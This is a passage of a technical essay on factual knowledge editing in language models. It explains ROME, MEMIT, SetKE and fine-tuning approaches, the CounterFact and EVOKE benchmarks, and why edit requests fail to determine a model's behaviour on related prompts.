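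$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P)=\sum_{s}p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{P(s)}$$

It is zero for a perfect fit. A text with $p(s)=0$ adds nothing to the sum, whatever probability the model gives it.

Now suppose the data is the edit request. It contains one text $s^*$, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome", so $p(s^*)=1$ and the sum reduces to $-\log P(s^*)$. Let $z$ be a question outside the request, such as "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" Since $s^*$ doesn't begin with $z$, the model's answer to $z$ doesn't affect $P(s^*)$. Two models that differ only in how they continue $z$ therefore have the same loss. The usual editing loss covers even less, because it scores only the target and not the words of the prompt.

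This is called functional non-identifiability, meaning that more than one function from prompts to answers fits the data. Ye and colleagues add that different weights can compute the same function, so even a request that specified every answer wouldn't determine the weights. The table shows invented probabilities for two imaginary edited models.

| Prompt | Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
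| The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | Rome | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is | Italy | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| The engineer whose company built the Eiffel Tower was Gustave | Eiffel | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| The Louvre is located in the city of | Paris | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Both models have a loss of about 0.01 on the request. Model A now places the tower in Italy and preserves the other two facts. Model B outputs "Rome" for too many prompts and still doesn't place the tower in Italy. An editing method that uses only the loss has no basis for selecting A over B.

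The result about language models comes from *Position* by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), who also demonstrated it in an experiment. They trained a small model on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no "a" comes after a "b". They then gave it prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still made the numbers equal. It did in 43.7 per cent of cases. Two other models had extra training, one with helpful examples and one with misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the broken prompts.

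Reizinger and colleagues prove, for one theoretical setting, that a model can fit the data arbitrarily closely and still lack the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, even though the data would otherwise lead one to expect that ability. Their result is an answer to the objection that real language models give every text some probability and that editing stops short of a perfect fit.

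But the argument only shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee good answers elsewhere, not that the answers will be bad. The small model did much better on the broken prompts than an untrained one, which scored zero. An edited model has also been trained on many texts that put the Eiffel Tower in France, so its old weights already make "France" the likely answer to the question about the country. That answer will stay the same unless the edit happens to change it.

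Adding the question to the request, with the target "Italy", specifies only the answer to that question. Ye and colleagues note that covering many questions this way takes a lot of data and computing, which editing was supposed to avoid.

### What selects the edited model

A tiny artificial model shows how training ends up with one solution when many would fit. Suppose it can only answer "Rome" or "Paris", and that its logit for Rome minus its logit for Paris is

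$$d=-3+aT+bC$$

where $T$ is 1 if the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a city and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$ and $b$ start at zero. The edit prompt has $T=C=1$, and giving Rome a probability of 0.99 requires $d\approx4.6$, so $a+b$ must be 7.6. This is one equation with two unknowns. The prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" has $T=0$ and $C=1$, so its answer depends on $b$ alone.

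| How training changes the weights | $a$ | $b$ | Probability that the Louvre is in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ may change | 7.6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only $b$ may change | 0 | 7.6 | 0.99 |
| Both change, with equal learning rates | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.69 |
| Both change, with a learning rate three times as high for $a$ | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.25 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. All four edited models satisfy the request equally well. Changing only $a$ also makes "Rome" more likely in every other sentence about the tower, although it looks best here. MEMIT has a similar problem because it ties the new answer too closely to the subject's name.

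Real models show the same pattern. In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues left the original weights of Llama3-8B-Instruct alone and trained small added matrices, called adapters, in its attention layers. The edited model reproduced the requested answer perfectly whether they put adapters on one of the four kinds of attention matrix or on all four, but its score on reworded questions was 23.49 with one and 75.18 with all four. Using all four also disturbed unrelated answers more, lowering the locality score from 54.58 to 36.62.

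The weights before the edit also matter. Jang and colleagues trained a second copy of Pythia-410M on the same statements of new capitals as the first. Before that, they had trained the second copy on other capitals in five formats, including questions and instructions, and the first copy on those capitals only as statements. The second copy answered 97.7 per cent of the list prompts correctly and the first answered none, although neither had been trained on the list format in this experiment. When the capitals in the earlier examples were wrong, the model still answered 63.9 per cent of the list prompts correctly.

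Ye and colleagues found that a single optimiser setting can matter more than a carefully designed remedy for Editing Overfit. Zhang and colleagues use this term for cases where an edited model gives the edit's target as the answer to questions where it makes no sense. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On such questions, GPT-J gave the edit's target an average probability of 0.27 per cent before editing and 25.8 per cent after edits with MEMIT.

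Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), adds constraints at three stages of fact recall. The constraints are meant to make the edited model use the new fact as an unedited model would if given the fact in its prompt. With LTI, the probability of the target fell from 25.8 to 16.35 per cent.

MEMIT and similar methods search for a new internal vector to represent the subject, then change the weights so that the model produces this vector. Most use the learning rate of 0.5 inherited from ROME and MEMIT, along with a step that shrinks the vector if it gets too long. Ye and colleagues found that this learning rate produces vectors far longer than the model's normal ones, and that shrinking them still leaves them outside the normal range. With a lower learning rate, the vectors looked normal. Researchers had little reason to question the original setting because the search is fast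 and reaches a low loss.

They then compared ordinary MEMIT, MEMIT with LTI, and MEMIT with a lower learning rate of 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering the learning rate beat LTI on every measure. Three of the researchers had helped design LTI, so they were correcting their own earlier work.

The comparison changed more than one setting, because Ye and colleagues also raised the maximum number of search steps from 25 to 100 so that the slower search could finish. They don't report a version of LTI with the lower learning rate, which might have done better still. Even so, the experiment shows that a setting unrelated to the fact can strongly affect the model's output about it.

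### How confident the model should be

The pair also doesn't specify how confident the model should be. The loss for "Rome" keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so in practice the final probability depends on when training stops. Someone who wanted 80 per cent could use a weighted loss with two targets:

$$-0.8\,\log p(\text{Rome}\mid x)-0.2\,\log p(\text{Paris}\mid x)$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives Rome a probability of 0.8 and Paris 0.2. But minimising the loss sets only the token probabilities, and a model can also state its 80 per cent confidence in words, as with the credences about the tower's history.

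Hase and colleagues explain how an edit can change the wrong measure of a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*, and a user wants to raise this to 95 per cent. Training the title's probability to 0.95 may not change the confidence expressed in the model's answers. The user could instead train the model to output the title followed by a statement that it is 95 per cent sure. But if that whole answer has a probability of 1, the title must too, because the answer begins with it. Anyone who looked only at the token probabilities would then conclude that the model was certain.

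The non-identifiability argument explains why the first kind of training can fail. The request doesn't contain the prompt "How sure are you?", so the loss doesn't constrain the model's answer to it.

There is also evidence that models compute stated confidence partly separately from the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered internal states of Google's Gemma 3 27B at different points in the text. Altering the states just after the answer raised or lowered the confidence the model then stated, but altering them where the model produces the answer's first token did not. The states after the answer also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain. The study didn't involve editing facts, so it makes a mismatch between the answer and the stated confidence plausible after an edit, but doesn't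 show how often one happens.

Developers can train stated confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model write "Confidence:" and a number from 0 to 100 after its answer, and trains the probabilities of those numbers to match how often the answers are correct. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) instead trains models to state a confidence that matches their token probabilities. This worked for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, but the method needs improvement for other models and had mixed effects on answer accuracy. It helps most when the token probabilities are reliable, but after an edit they may mainly reflect how long the training ran.

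## Writing the edit as a subject, a relation and an object

A triple such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) shows which words name the subject, because the subject, the relation and the object each have a fixed position. A prompt and its target are two strings of text in which those words are not marked. Locate-then-edit methods use the subject given in the triple to find its name in a prompt and change how the model processes it.

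### From a triple to a prompt

The triple still has to become a sentence for the model. Each relation usually has a template, a sentence with a blank for the subject, such as "{} is located in the city of". Filling the blank with a subject gives the prompt, and the object becomes the target. A program can then use the template to write prompts for thousands of subjects.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in this way. They took true triples and hand-written templates from ParaRel, an earlier collection whose subjects, relations and objects all have entries in the public database Wikidata. For each triple, they drew a false object from those that occur with the same relation, so the false location for a university is another city. CounterFact has 21,919 records with 20,391 different subjects, but only 749 different objects. The table shows record 1067, which changes Gazi University's location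 from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Gazi University | Fills the blank in the template |
| Relation | P159, Wikidata's code for the location of a headquarters | Determines which templates fit |
| Template | "The headquarters of {} is in" | Becomes the prompt |
| New object | Glasgow | The target |
| True object | Ankara | Comparison with the target |
| Two paraphrase prompts | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | The answer should now be Glasgow |
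| Ten neighbourhood prompts | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | The answer should still be Ankara |
| Ten generation prompts, some repeated | "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including" | The model continues the text freely |

Each record also includes Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true, to compare with the text the edited model writes.

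ROME uses only the subject, the template and the new object. The true object is used in scoring, where an edit succeeds if the edited model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". The edit would still succeed if the model gave "Istanbul" a higher probability than either.

The template also loses information. Wikidata gives each thing its own code, even if two things share a name, but the prompt contains only the name. In one record, Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", which Wikidata identifies as a kind of music. The prompt doesn't mention music. After edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL wrote about Jakobsen's pastoral novels, and GPT-J wrote about him grazing livestock in meadows. Automatic assembly can also produce a request with no clear meaning. One edit in the data that Ye and colleagues used makes German an official language "in English plural", which is not a place.

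### How ROME uses the three parts

To decide where in GPT-2 XL to write a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss.

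Further tests suggested that most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules in the middle layers. Each module processes one token at a time. Its first half computes a vector $k$, the key, from the token's current state. A matrix $W$ then maps the key to another vector, the value $Wk$, which the network adds to the token's state. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key, and edits it in one layer, the 18th of 48 in GPT-2 XL.

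ROME uses the last token of every subject, though that isn't always the best place for the edit. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" did not. ROME's edit has three steps.

The first step computes a key for the subject $s$. ROME puts short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject's name, reads the key at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average:

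$$k_*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

The random texts make the key depend less on what comes before the name. Without them, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The second step searches for a value. Let $p_z$ be the model's probabilities when the module outputs the vector $z$ at the subject's last token, and let $q$ be the edit prompt. ROME looks for the $z$ that minimises

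$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log p_z(o^*\mid x_j+q)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_z(\cdot\mid q')\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid q')\big)$$

The first term is the familiar loss for the new object $o^*$. The second compares the model's predictions with the original ones for a prompt $q'$ of the form "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The vector that minimizes their sum is $v_*$, and it is found before any weights change.

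The third step changes $W$ so that the key $k_*$ returns the value $v_*$:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Among all changes to the weights that store the new value, the change to $\hat W$ alters the values of those common keys the least. It is a rank-one change, so it shifts the output for every key in the same direction, $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on the key.

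As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose keys have two coordinates and the value is a single number that measures how strongly the layer pushes the model towards "Rome". Let $W$ start at $(0,0)$, the tower's key be $(1,1)$ and the desired value be 5. Ordinary text uses the first coordinate more than the second, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives $\hat W=(1,4)$. If the two diagonal entries were equal, the result would be $(2.5,2.5)$.

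| Token and question | Key | Push towards "Rome" | Push if $C$ treated both coordinates alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tower", in a question about its city | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| "Tower", in a question about its builder | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| "Louvre" | (1, 0.2) | 1.8 | 3 |
| An ordinary word | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.5 |

Using $C$ protects the Louvre and ordinary words, but it can't separate the first two rows, because the key depends only on the subject. The relation enters in the second step as part of the prompt $q$, but the resulting value appears whenever the model processes the tower's name. ROME relies on the later layers to use that value only in answers about location.

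When this works, the edit changes much more than the model's completion of the edited statement. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-2 XL generated text that placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. For comparison, Meng and colleagues made the same edit by changing attention weights in a late layer. That model also completed the original statement with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it generated text that described the tower as a symbol of France.

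ROME also did well on CounterFact as a whole. On GPT-2 XL, it made the new object more probable than the true one for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases, while the true object remained more probable for 75.4 per cent of neighbourhood prompts, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Plain fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9 and 40.4 per cent on these two measures. But neighbourhood prompts name a different subject with the same relation, and CounterFact has no test for the same subject with a different relation, so it could easily miss the problem in the second row of the toy table.

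### Other questions about the same subject

EVOKE, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes both tests. In one record, the edit changes Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. A same-subject prompt is about Hughes's profession, and the answer should still be "musician". A same-relation prompt is about Max Mosley's place of origin, and the answer should still be "London". The model fails if it gives "Philadelphia" a higher probability than the correct answer.

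Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that, after ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 54.2 per cent on same-subject prompts, where it was wrong, and 2.5 per cent on same-relation prompts. Ye and colleagues repeated both tests on newer models in 2026. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model failed.

| Model | Shared with the edit | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
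|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Subject | 2.2 | 88.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Relation | 10.4 | 92.2 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Subject | 2.4 | 99.8 | 50.9 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Relation | 16.2 | 98.4 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Subject | 6.3 | 91.7 | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Relation | 13.8 | 93.1 | 18.4 | 18.6 |

The unedited models already failed some prompts, especially the same-relation ones. Compared with those models, MEMIT raised the failure rate by 68 to 71 percentage points on same-subject prompts, but by only 5 to 8 points on same-relation prompts. Fine-tuning, which doesn't use the triple's structure, failed almost every prompt. The subject label therefore helps by keeping most of the damage away from other subjects, but it also concentrates the damage on the subject of the edit.

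Ye and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rule that MEMIT writes into the model. The rule could be "give the new answer when the question is about this subject and this relation", or just "give the new answer when this subject appears". Both fit the request, so the request alone doesn't identify the rule, a problem called non-identifiability.

These figures compare only two answers in plain text, so they don't show how often a user would see the wrong one. Ye and colleagues got better results in chat, but those results don't show this either, because their chat questions tested whether the model could combine the edited fact with another. They didn't repeat the same-subject test in chat.

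ROME's safeguard, the prompt "Eiffel Tower is a", covers only statements about what kind of thing the subject is, and it can fail even for those. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game.

When Zhang and colleagues added other facts about the same subject to the edit request, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters in an edit about its founder, MEMIT did better on all their overfitting tests. Editing many unrelated facts in one batch made little difference, probably because each subject still had only one fact. With the extra facts, the request also specifies which answers about the subject to keep, but someone has to choose those facts and check that they are still true after the edit.

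### Reversed statements and wrong relations

A triple has a direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because ROME stores the new value under a key for the subject's name, and a prompt that starts from the city doesn't contain that name before the answer. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "The iron tower in Rome is called the" contains "Rome", but the edit didn't target the key for "Rome".

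*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* traces this limit to the order in which most language models process text. When such a model reaches the word "Tower", it has processed only the words before it, so it forms a key for the subject but none for an object that comes later. Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In these models, the wording of the relation enters the subject's internal state in the first layer. When the subject is hidden, the wording enters the object's state in the first layer too.

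The paper's method, Multi-View Edit, uses this to make two kinds of training exercise from one statement. The forward kind hides the object and trains the model to fill in the new one. The reverse kind shows the new object, hides the subject, and trains the model to recover it. The method then writes a separate value for each direction. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream-7B. Published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points, though this compares different models as well as different methods.

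Reversing a triple doesn't always produce a question with a single answer. Reversing "The capital of Italy is Rome" does, because a capital normally belongs to one country. But Rome has many landmarks, so "Colosseum" would still be a good answer to "Name a landmark in Rome" if the Eiffel Tower were there. An automatic method that reverses every triple would train the model to prefer "Eiffel Tower", so the user has to specify which relations can be reversed.

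The usual format also assumes that the error is in the object. Suppose a model gives Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace. Curie worked in Paris, so the model has connected the right person with the right city through the wrong relation. The correction would replace (Curie, born in, Paris) with (Curie, worked in, Paris), but a standard request can't express this as one change. The correction would take one edit to set the birthplace to Warsaw and perhaps another to set the place of work to Paris. Someone who knew that Paris was wrong but didn't know the true birthplace couldn't write the first edit, because it requires a new object.

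ROME has no obvious place to store such a change either. When Meng and colleagues tried it at different tokens and layers, edits worked best at the subject's last token. Using earlier or later tokens, including those of the relation, gave poor results on paraphrases, neighbouring subjects or both. These edits still replaced the object, so the experiment doesn't rule out a method that edits relations. But it suggests that moving ROME's key to the relation's words wouldn't be enough.

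### Several right objects, and dates

Tom Hanks is an actor, a producer and a director. If an edit replaces "actor" with "chemist" as his occupation, the triple (Tom Hanks, occupation, chemist) could mean that he is only a chemist, that he is a chemist, producer and director, or that he is a chemist in addition to his three earlier occupations.

In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) study edits where one subject and relation have several objects. Their main example is the Roman Empire, which was in both Europe and Asia. Changing "Europe" to "Africa" should leave "Asia" alone, but the two triples have the same subject and relation, so they share a prompt. An edit that fits "Africa" perfectly leaves no probability for "Asia", and a later edit that fits "Asia" perfectly leaves none for "Africa". Wei and colleagues also found that triples like these activate many of the same neurons in GPT-2,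 and they argue that later edits overwrite earlier ones.

They propose replacing the object in the request with a set:

$$(s,r,\{\text{Europe},\text{Asia}\})\rightarrow(s,r,\{\text{Africa},\text{Asia}\})$$

Their method, SetKE, pairs each wanted object with one of the model's predicted objects, choosing the pairing with the highest total probability, and then trains on all the pairs. Suppose the first prediction gives Africa 0.5 and Asia 0.4, and the second gives Africa 0.4 and Asia 0.1 (invented numbers). Pairing Africa with the first prediction, its best match, leaves Asia with the second, for a total of 0.6. The reverse pairing totals 0.8, so SetKE uses that. The rest of the edit follows MEMIT.

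Wei and colleagues tested SetKE on EditSet, their collection of facts with at least three objects each. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, SetKE succeeded on 95.9 per cent of edit prompts, ROME on 75.3 per cent and MEMIT on 61.1 per cent. Much of the benefit may come from presenting all the objects together. On the larger GPT-J, joining the objects into one long target raised MEMIT's success from 67.5 to 82.3 per cent, although SetKE with separate objects reached 90.1 per cent.

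The test doesn't fully address the Roman Empire problem. It compares the probabilities of new objects with those of old ones, so it doesn't check whether the model would list the whole set. In the sample record that Wei and colleagues print, the edit changes the Byzantine Empire's continents from Europe, Africa and Asia to Oceania, Antarctica and North America. Because every object changes, this record can't be used to test whether an edit preserves the objects it should keep.

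The problem is also less common in existing data than their headline count suggests. In a sample of 10,000 CounterFact records, all but 592 overlapped with other triples by their definition. But most of these overlaps involved different subjects with the same relation and object, such as two buildings in Paris. Only 315 records shared both subject and relation. This low number may reflect how researchers choose test facts more than how often questions about people, companies and countries have several right answers.

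For many facts, the correct object also changes over time. Wikidata can attach start and end dates to a statement, but a CounterFact record has no field for them. Someone could write a date into the template, as in "Since 2020, {} has stood in the city of". With ROME, this would change the prompt used to find the value but not the key, which would still come from random text followed by the subject's name. The edited model is therefore likely to favour "Rome" for 1950 as well.

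When an edit doesn't specify dates or other details, edited models generate their own. One CounterFact edit changes Garth Knox's native city to Frankfurt. GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on this edit, wrote that Knox's family came from the former Soviet Union and moved to Germany in the 1980s. After a ROME edit, the same model wrote that Knox was born and educated in Frankfurt. GPT-J, also edited with ROME, placed his parents in Frankfurt but his birth in Hanover, which contradicts the edit.

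### Cutting a narrative into triples

A user could add more triples to supply the date and circumstances that a single triple may leave out. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to convert whole narratives into triples. They started from universe contexts, which are multi-paragraph descriptions of a world where a false fact is true. They turned each clause into a one-sentence claim and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite the claim with a subject, an old object and a new object. One edit changed the best temperature for baking a cake from 350 to 450 degrees Fahrenheit. They then applied the edits to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with AlphaEdit.

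Many clauses didn't fit the subject-relation-object form. One false claim was that a 2022 Kansas amendment on abortion, which voters actually rejected, had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The shortest version, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other claims. Naming the state, year and topic makes the claim clear but the subject long.

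The long subject causes trouble because AlphaEdit reads the key at the subject's last token, where the model's internal state contains information about the whole sentence so far. The edit therefore attaches the new object to the long description as well as to the amendment, and a later question that mentions only "the Kansas vote" may produce a rather different key. ROME's averaging over random texts reduces the influence of words that don't matter, but here the extra words identify the subject, so averaging them away would make the claim unclear.

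Slocum and colleagues got the best results when the subject and object were short and close together, and each claim had just enough context to make sense alone. Even then, the edits often changed one part or consequence of the story without producing a coherent whole. The edited models did poorly on tasks that used the false fact indirectly, much worse than models trained on synthetic documents.

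The researchers also checked whether AlphaEdit simply had too little data. They generated many different rewrites of each claim instead of one, but this didn't consistently improve the results, so a shortage of data is a less likely explanation. The triples may not be the only cause, since AlphaEdit stores each association separately and another method might combine the same list better. But converting a narrative into triples loses information before any edit is made. A narrative can state that the tower moved *because* Paris sold it, and that the move explains why an old photograph shows it by the Seine. Separate triples can contain the sale, the move and the photograph, but not the reasons that connect them, unless someone writes another claim for each connection.

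### Where triples work well

Triples are still convenient for short, separate facts such as the location of a headquarters. The request is easy to write because one template works for every subject with that relation. The edit can also take little compute. ROME took about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL with a single graphics card.

Their fixed form also makes large collections easy to inspect. A program can find every request with the same subject and relation and flag those that give different objects. Wei and colleagues used this kind of comparison to count overlaps. It also showed that 3,486 of 9,218 triples in one collection of multi-hop questions, and 1,772 of 1,868 in another, were exact duplicates. Reporting the number of edits without this check could easily overstate how many different facts a method had changed.

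A database also helps with the tests. Meng and colleagues found neighbouring subjects by searching Wikidata for other things with the same relation and true object, such as other organisations with headquarters in Ankara. A similar search could list all of Tom Hanks's recorded occupations before anyone replaced one of them. If the edit were given as a passage of text, a person or another model would first have to work out which facts the passage contains.

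## Adding rewordings of the same fact

A user who finds that an edit works for only one phrasing can add more phrasings to the request. Together they form a paraphrase set, a group of prompts that ask the same thing and share one target. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes using such a set as training data or to test whether an edit made with one wording also works for others. If the same wordings are used for both, the test measures only reliability, because a model that had memorised each sentence separately would get full marks.

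### Training on some wordings and testing on others

The method that De Cao and colleagues introduced is KE, one of the learned editors. A network $g$ reads a prompt $x$, the model's old answer $y$ and the new answer $a$, and outputs a change to the model's weights $\theta$. The editor's own weights, $\phi$, come from solving this problem over many sample edits:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\hat x\in P^x}L(\hat x,a;\theta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta,\theta')\le m,\qquad \theta'=\theta+g(x,y,a;\phi)$$

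The set $P^x$ contains $x$ and its rewordings. $C$ measures how much the model's predictions change on other inputs, and $m$ is the largest change allowed. The sum runs over all the rewordings, but the editor $g$ receives only $x$, so it has to learn weight changes that also work for wordings it isn't given. Someone who later uses it to edit a fact supplies a single prompt.

This raised accuracy on rewordings from 82.7 to 95.3 per cent in a fact-checking task, where the model labels claims as true or false, and from 86.5 to 91.2 per cent in question answering. Accuracy on the edits and on other inputs hardly changed. For comparison, fine-tuning the model's first layer succeeded on every fact-checking edit but on only 42.2 per cent of the rewordings.

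Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured how much a test overstates a method's success when the method has already seen the test wordings. They built an add-on for ROME and trained it on alternative names for each subject. The success rate rose from 61.0 to 88.0 per cent on the names used in training, but from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent on other names for the same subjects, less than half the gain.

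### Where the rewordings come from

Many editing studies take their rewordings from zsRE, a question set built to train systems that extract facts from text (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017, *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*). Levy and colleagues showed paid workers four sentences about different subjects, with each subject replaced by "x" and the answer underlined. The workers wrote a question about x that the underlined words would answer in all four sentences. Other workers then tried to answer each question from new sentences, and Levy and colleagues discarded the questions they got wrong too often.

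This left 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, at a total cost of about $1,250. The cost was low because each template works for every subject of its relation. For example, "What is x's alma mater?" and "Where did x graduate from?" can be asked about anyone with a degree.

When De Cao and colleagues used zsRE, only 30 per cent of its examples had rewordings, and their fact-checking data had none. They generated more by translating prompts into German and back.

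A cheaper approach is to keep the prompt and put random text in front of it, as ROME and MEMIT do. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, applied this to fine-tuning. One of their training examples reads "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They call such examples pseudo-paraphrases, since the prompt itself keeps its wording. They fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits, with these results in per cent:

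| Training data | Edit prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edits | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| The edits, with 15 pseudo-paraphrases each | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| The same, with 20 unedited facts per edit | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

Training on pseudo-paraphrases greatly improved the model's answers to real rewordings, although the training data contained no real rewordings. Some of the gain may come from training longer on each fact. Training on 15 exact copies of each prompt could test this. The pseudo-paraphrases did little to improve answers about neighbouring subjects, which improved only when the training data included facts that the edit should not change. The model's free text also became repetitive, and Gangadhar and Stratos had to add ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data to restore most of its fluency.

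Fine-tuning has since become much better at learning the edits themselves. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had trained on each edit until the model learned it and then moved on, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. When one standard method was changed to train repeatedly on the whole set of edits, each of three models learned at least 99.7 per cent of them. But accuracy on rewordings ranged from 77.6 to 91.8 per cent on zsRE and from 35.4 to 75.1 per cent on CounterFact.

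Yang and colleagues point out that each edit had only one question-answer pair, and they recommend adding data as Gangadhar and Stratos did. Because they expected extra data to fix the problem with rewordings, they chose which layers to train mainly by how well the model kept its general abilities. The result was LocFT-BF, the method that had near-perfect reliability but very low locality in Jeong and colleagues' comparison.

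The extra wordings don't always have to be about the edited fact. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, varied wordings about other capitals were enough, and KE also uses other facts to learn about rewording. A developer who makes many edits might therefore need to write varied wordings only once, instead of a paraphrase set for every fact.

### Which changes of wording break an edit

Some rewordings lower an edit's success rate far more than others. Yan and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B with facts from CounterFact and counted an edit as successful if the new object was the model's most probable answer. The table shows the success rates in per cent, and its examples use the Eiffel Tower in place of the original subjects.

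| Change to the prompt | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Long unrelated text in front | 512 tokens about something else, then the same prompt | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Other words around the name | The Eiffel Tower can be found in | 63.8 | 71.9 |
| Another name for the subject | The Iron Lady is located in the city of | 61.0 | 73.3 |
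| The name's tokens in a different order | The Tower Eiffel is located in the city of | 13.0 | 30.0 |

Long text before the prompt probably does the least damage because both methods already put random text there when they make the edit. The row for other words combines synonyms and ordinary changes of sentence order. ROME's 63.8 per cent is far below its paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL, partly because Meng and colleagues calculated that score by comparing the new object only with the true one.

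In the last row, Yan and colleagues turned "Slovenia" into "ia Sloven", which they acknowledge doesn't have the same meaning. Users are unlikely to type that, so the low scores overstate the problem, but they do show how strongly these methods depend on the exact form of the name.

This follows from ROME's formula, which ties the new value $v_*$ to the key $k_*$ for one form of the name. If another name produces the key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output for that name by

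$$\hat Wk-Wk=\beta\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad \beta=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The number $\beta$ is the share of the edit that reaches the other name, and it is 1 for the original key. In Llama-2-7B, $\beta$ was mostly below 0.4 for other names and shuffled names, and sometimes no higher than for a random key. When long text preceded the original name, $\beta$ was between 0.2 and 0.9.

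In the toy example from the previous section, the tower's key was $(1,1)$ and the edit pushed the model towards "Rome" with a strength of 5. If the nickname "Iron Lady" has the key $(0.8,0.1)$, then $\beta$ is 0.24 and the push is $5 \times 0.24 = 1.2$. The Louvre, with the key $(1,0.2)$, got a push of 1.8, so the edit affects a different building more than it affects the tower's nickname.

A larger $v_*$ would strengthen the edit's effect on the nickname, but also on the Louvre. Real models have the same problem. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys close to the key for the basketball player Michael Jordan. The closest came from a passage ending in "Kobe", the name of another player. An edit strong enough to work for every nickname of Jordan's could easily change answers about Kobe Bryant.

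Yan and colleagues' add-on, Robust Edit Pathway, moves the keys of alternative names closer to $k_*$ and uses a gate meant to leave other tokens unchanged. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, locality fell slightly, from 96.1 to 94.6 per cent. With EMMET, another locate-then-edit method, on Qwen2-7B, it fell from 92.5 to 76.4 per cent. The add-on also needs a list of names for each subject, which they got from GPT-4o-mini.

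### Other languages

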